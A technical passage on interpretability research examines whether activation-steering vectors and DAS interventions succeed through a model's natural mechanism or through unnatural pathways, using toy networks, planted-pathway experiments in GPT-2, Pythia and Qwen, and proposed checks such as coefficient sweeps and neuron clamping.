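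Milano and Marocco did find a contrast, but only in a qualitative comparison with a simple instruction. The disclaimers may be the original model's reaction to being asked to act ill, and a more careful prompt might avoid them. Milano and Marocco also didn't examine hidden states, so the two models could share a paranoia direction and differ mainly in whether something else triggers the disclaimers.

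Chen's method could test this. An experimenter would extract a paranoia vector from the prompted Qwen model, leaving out answers with disclaimers, and measure how much of the trained model's shift lies along that vector. Removing that part of the shift would show whether the paranoid interpretations depend on it. If they remained, the trained model would be producing them through something the prompt-derived direction doesn't capture.

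## Steering that gives the right answer through the wrong mechanism

In many steering studies, researchers add a vector v, observe a behaviour B, and infer that the model uses v when it shows B without steering. For example, if adding a refusal vector makes a model decline to give a cake recipe, they usually conclude that the model also refuses harmful requests by moving its hidden state along that vector.

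This inference assumes that the later layers process the edited state as they process states produced by ordinary text. But a neuron that stays at zero on all ordinary text can switch on when a vector pushes the state far enough. If that neuron makes refusal more likely, the experiment gives the expected result through a computation that plays no part in ordinary refusals. Mishra and colleagues proved that steering with a fixed vector almost surely produces states that no prompt can, so the question is whether that difference affects what the later layers compute.

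A successful steering vector also isn't unique. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if a small change w to the state has no first-order effect on the logits, then the steering vectors v and v + w work equally well. For each of five traits, they also compared the difference-of-means vector with the direction in which activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two was between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the trait scores they produced differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. That result is hard to interpret, because two vectors also score alike if neither changes the trait much.

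### Harmless and pernicious departures

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, measured how far three common interventions take a model from its natural states. The interventions were adding a difference of means, replacing states with their reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a direction or subspace to carry one piece of information, so that replacing the part of a state that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part from another input changes the model's answer accordingly. All three interventions produced sets of states that were further from the natural ones than two natural sets were from each other.

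Such a departure is harmless if the later layers don't use it, as the unembedding didn't use the third coordinate in the toy model with the tokens "yes" and "no". A new combination of values can also be harmless. Suppose the later layers use only the sign of one coordinate, which is 3 in happy stories and 1 in sad ones. An edit that sets this coordinate to 1 but keeps the other features of a happy story creates a state that never occurs naturally, but the later layers compute the same result as they would for 3 because both values are positive.

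A departure is pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. In an example by Grant and colleagues, inputs of class A produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), while inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

n₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

n₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if their sum is positive. The difference of means from B to A is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the B states has these effects:

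| State | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input + v | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input + v | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector changes the answers on both B inputs to A. On the first, it works entirely through n₃, which is zero on every natural input. On the second, it works through n₁, which the first A input also uses. Whether the vector works through a neuron that natural inputs activate therefore depends on the input being steered.

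Grant and colleagues then moved the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. The sum fell back to zero, which they take to confirm that the change of answer depended on leaving the natural states. But the same correction also undoes the change on the second B input, because it moves both edited states to the average A state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is zero. Projecting onto natural states can therefore remove an effect without showing which neurons caused it.

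A pernicious departure can also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the edited state still gives A in some contexts, but a contextual signal too weak to affect the answer in natural runs can change it to a third class.

Whether an unnatural pathway is a problem depends on the claim. If adding a steering vector v makes a model polite through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, the result still supports the claim that v makes the model polite, but not the claim that the model represents politeness with v.

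As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training that grows with the distance between the edited state and the average natural state with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the edited states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a small synthetic network, it also helped the subspace work on classes outside its training data. But the penalty discourages both harmless and harmful departures from natural states, and Grant and colleagues say it only reduces the risk of hidden pathways. It also requires a training step, and computing a difference of means doesn't involve one.

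### How common are such illusions?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda had already disputed this for trained directions in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They illustrated an "interpretability illusion" with a network that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first coordinate varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. The output therefore comes entirely from the third coordinate.

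Suppose the network runs on 1, and the experimenter replaces the state's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the component from a run on 5. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The swap produces this output by copying information from the disconnected first coordinate into the dormant second one.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. The model read sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other something, and it had to name the recipient. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, once among the neurons of an MLP and once in the residual stream. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where more than 100% reverses the preference:

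| What they swapped | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole state | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. No direction in the residual stream was disconnected from every later component, so the test there removed the part that does not affect three important attention heads. The paper argues that directions like the MLP one probably exist in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, even if the MLP has no role in the task. It recommends searching for directions in the residual stream and checking more than the final answer.

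Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry is common but reject the word "illusion". They show that Makelov's test can also rule out the right answer. In the copying network, the direction (0, 0, 1) is the obvious true mechanism, but removing its disconnected part leaves only 20% of its effect, so the swap from 1 to 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

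Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had replied to this kind of objection in advance, arguing that three components with effects of that size would be enough to change the answer. Their second experiment, on factual recall, is easier to criticise because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and didn't test whether it worked on others.

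The reply shows that a large disconnected part doesn't prove that a direction is spurious. But Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is weak evidence about what the MLP has learned.

A difference-of-means steering vector avoids this problem. If a coordinate has the same value on every input, the two averages are equal there, so the vector is zero at that coordinate. In the copying network, the vector is always a multiple of (1, 0, 1). A vector trained to produce the right output may be nonzero at such a coordinate. But a difference of means can still activate an unnatural neuron if it combines features that don't normally occur together, as in Grant's example, or if its coefficient is large.

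### Planting a wrong mechanism

Makelov, Wu and their colleagues couldn't determine which interventions worked for the wrong reason, because nobody knows all the mechanisms of a real model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this by planting pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose a verb ("The keys near the cabinet" requires "are") or a pronoun ("The king from Paris said that" requires "he").

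Each planted unit reads the input x of an MLP two or four layers after the edit, and computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where u is a direction and b is slightly larger than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. Suppose that largest value is 4 and b is 4.2. The unit is then zero on every benchmark prompt, but if an edit raises u·x to 5.2, the unit has a value of 1. In most of the experiments, overshooting by one natural standard deviation moved the difference between the two answers' logits by about 3.

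Liu and Chen sent the units' signals to four different places:

- In the silent version, new units write straight to the output.
- In the hijacked version, the units drive one existing neuron.
- In the distributed version, they drive 64 existing neurons.
- In the in-range version, they drive 128 existing neurons, but each stays within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural.

They then intervened on the residual stream by swapping in a whole state from another prompt, adding difference-of-means vectors with coefficients up to 5, or using one of several kinds of DAS. To find out which mechanism a successful intervention had used, they switched off the planted pathway. If the intervention no longer gave the intended answer, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

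They tested two kinds of warning sign. One is the distance between the edited state and natural states at the site of the edit. The other is a downstream test. It reruns the model while clamping each later MLP neuron at the final token to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. The score is

(loss of decision margin from clamping) / (typical natural margin)

where the margin is the difference between the two answers' logits, and a negative loss counts as zero. If clamping reduces the margin from 4 to 1 and a typical margin is 3, the score is 1. A harmless departure that leaves the later neurons unchanged scores zero.

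The table gives the range of AUROC across models and tasks, counting only successful interventions (0.5 is chance):

| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural state | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijacked | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

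On the pronoun task, distance from natural states was worse than chance at separating genuine successes from interventions that worked through the wrong mechanism, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46 for every model and pathway. The wrong-mechanism interventions tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger one. Distance did better when they included failed interventions, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.84, but a researcher interpreting a steering result already knows that the intervention succeeded.

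The downstream test did well on the first three pathways, partly because they push single units outside their natural range, which is what the test is designed to detect. Liu and Chen call these cases a sanity check. The in-range pathway is more informative, and clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on it in the three larger models. Projecting each layer's activity onto the pattern of similar natural runs before clamping raised the score to 0.73 to 0.85 in the Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. No method was reliable on Qwen's pronoun task.

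### Simple vectors and optimised directions

DAS training rewards the right answer regardless of which mechanism produces it, and DAS often found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with one of the first three pathways present, the pathway supplied most of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On the verb task, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 46% to 76% in the two largest models.

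They also prevented DAS from using the genuine signal by excluding the 32 directions with the most variance and the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of the pronoun examples, mostly through the planted pathways.

On the pronoun task in GPT-2, at least 98.5% of ordinary DAS's successes depended mainly on the pathway. Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut that share to under 5%, but also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix restricted DAS, which still relied on the pathway for at least 92% of its remaining successes. The penalty can redirect training towards the natural mechanism only if the search is allowed to use that mechanism.

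These experiments show what can happen when a hidden pathway exists. To see whether it happens in practice, Liu and Chen ran the downstream test on the four unmodified models and counted the successes that scored above 1. Whole-state swaps produced none, difference-of-means vectors produced at most 0.2% in any model and task, and ordinary DAS produced at most 0.8%.

Restricted DAS in Qwen was the exception. When the restriction excluded only the highest-variance direction and the ordinary DAS direction, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task scored above 1. All 59 came from edits at the final token. They may be wrong-mechanism successes, but clamping can overestimate a pathway's importance if later layers compensate for the clamp. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes under the same restriction scored above 1.

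The results for difference-of-means vectors are reassuring, but the test almost always misses one type of wrong mechanism. In the models with planted pathways, a score above 1 caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the three more visible pathways, but at most 2.6% for the in-range one. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, and the tasks have one-word answers. When a persona vector acts on hundreds of generated tokens, unnatural activity has many more chances to arise and spread through attention. The evidence therefore supports trusting simple vectors more than optimised subspaces, but mainly for short tasks like these.

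### Checks for a steering experiment

A steering study used to support a claim about the natural mechanism should include a prompt that produces the same behaviour about as often. The experimenter can run the steered and prompted models on the same fixed text and compare their later activity token by token. The difference between that prompt and a second, equally effective one serves as the baseline.

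As controls, Shih and colleagues rescale four other directions to the length of the steering vector v: the change that the correct prompt causes on the same input, the average of that change over other inputs, another task's vector, and a random direction. If a random direction of the same length works as well as v, we can learn little about v from the behaviour. If the prompt's own change fails at that length but v succeeds, v probably doesn't work by reproducing the prompt's local effect.

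The experimenter should also sweep the coefficient up from zero and report the smallest value that produces the behaviour. In the earlier example, u·x never exceeds 4 on natural inputs, and the planted unit switches on at 4.2. If an input starts at 2 and each increase of 1 in the coefficient adds 1 to u·x, the planted unit is still off at a coefficient of 2 and reaches 0.8 at 3. Behaviour that appears at a coefficient of 1 therefore can't depend on that unit, but behaviour that first appears at 3 might. The sweep should track log-odds as well as the rate of the behaviour.

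At each steering coefficient, the study should measure how far the steered state is from natural states and run a downstream test. A large distance shows that the edit is unusual, but a small one doesn't rule out a wrong mechanism. For a refusal vector, the experimenter should record the ranges of later neurons during unsteered refusals of harmful requests, then clamp the neurons to those ranges. If clamping removes the steered refusals but leaves natural ones intact, the vector probably depends on activity that natural refusals don't use. If the steered refusals survive, an unnatural combination of neuron activations could still be responsible, so the experimenter should repeat the test with the projection.

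Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the circuit of connections that carries a refusal vector's effect in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. About a tenth of the connections after the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of the effect. In the two smaller models, they also compared a difference-of-means vector with two kinds of trained vector. The cosine similarities between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90%, and each vector still worked well when confined to another's circuit. So vectors that differ at the steering layer can act through nearly the same later computation.

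That agreement is between steering vectors, which could all cause refusals through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. To test whether steering works the way ordinary refusals do, an experimenter could trace the circuit that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in the unsteered model, then restrict the steering vector's effect to that circuit. If steering failed there but still worked when restricted to its own circuit of the same size, the vector would be a poor guide to how the model normally refuses, even if it reliably produced refusals.
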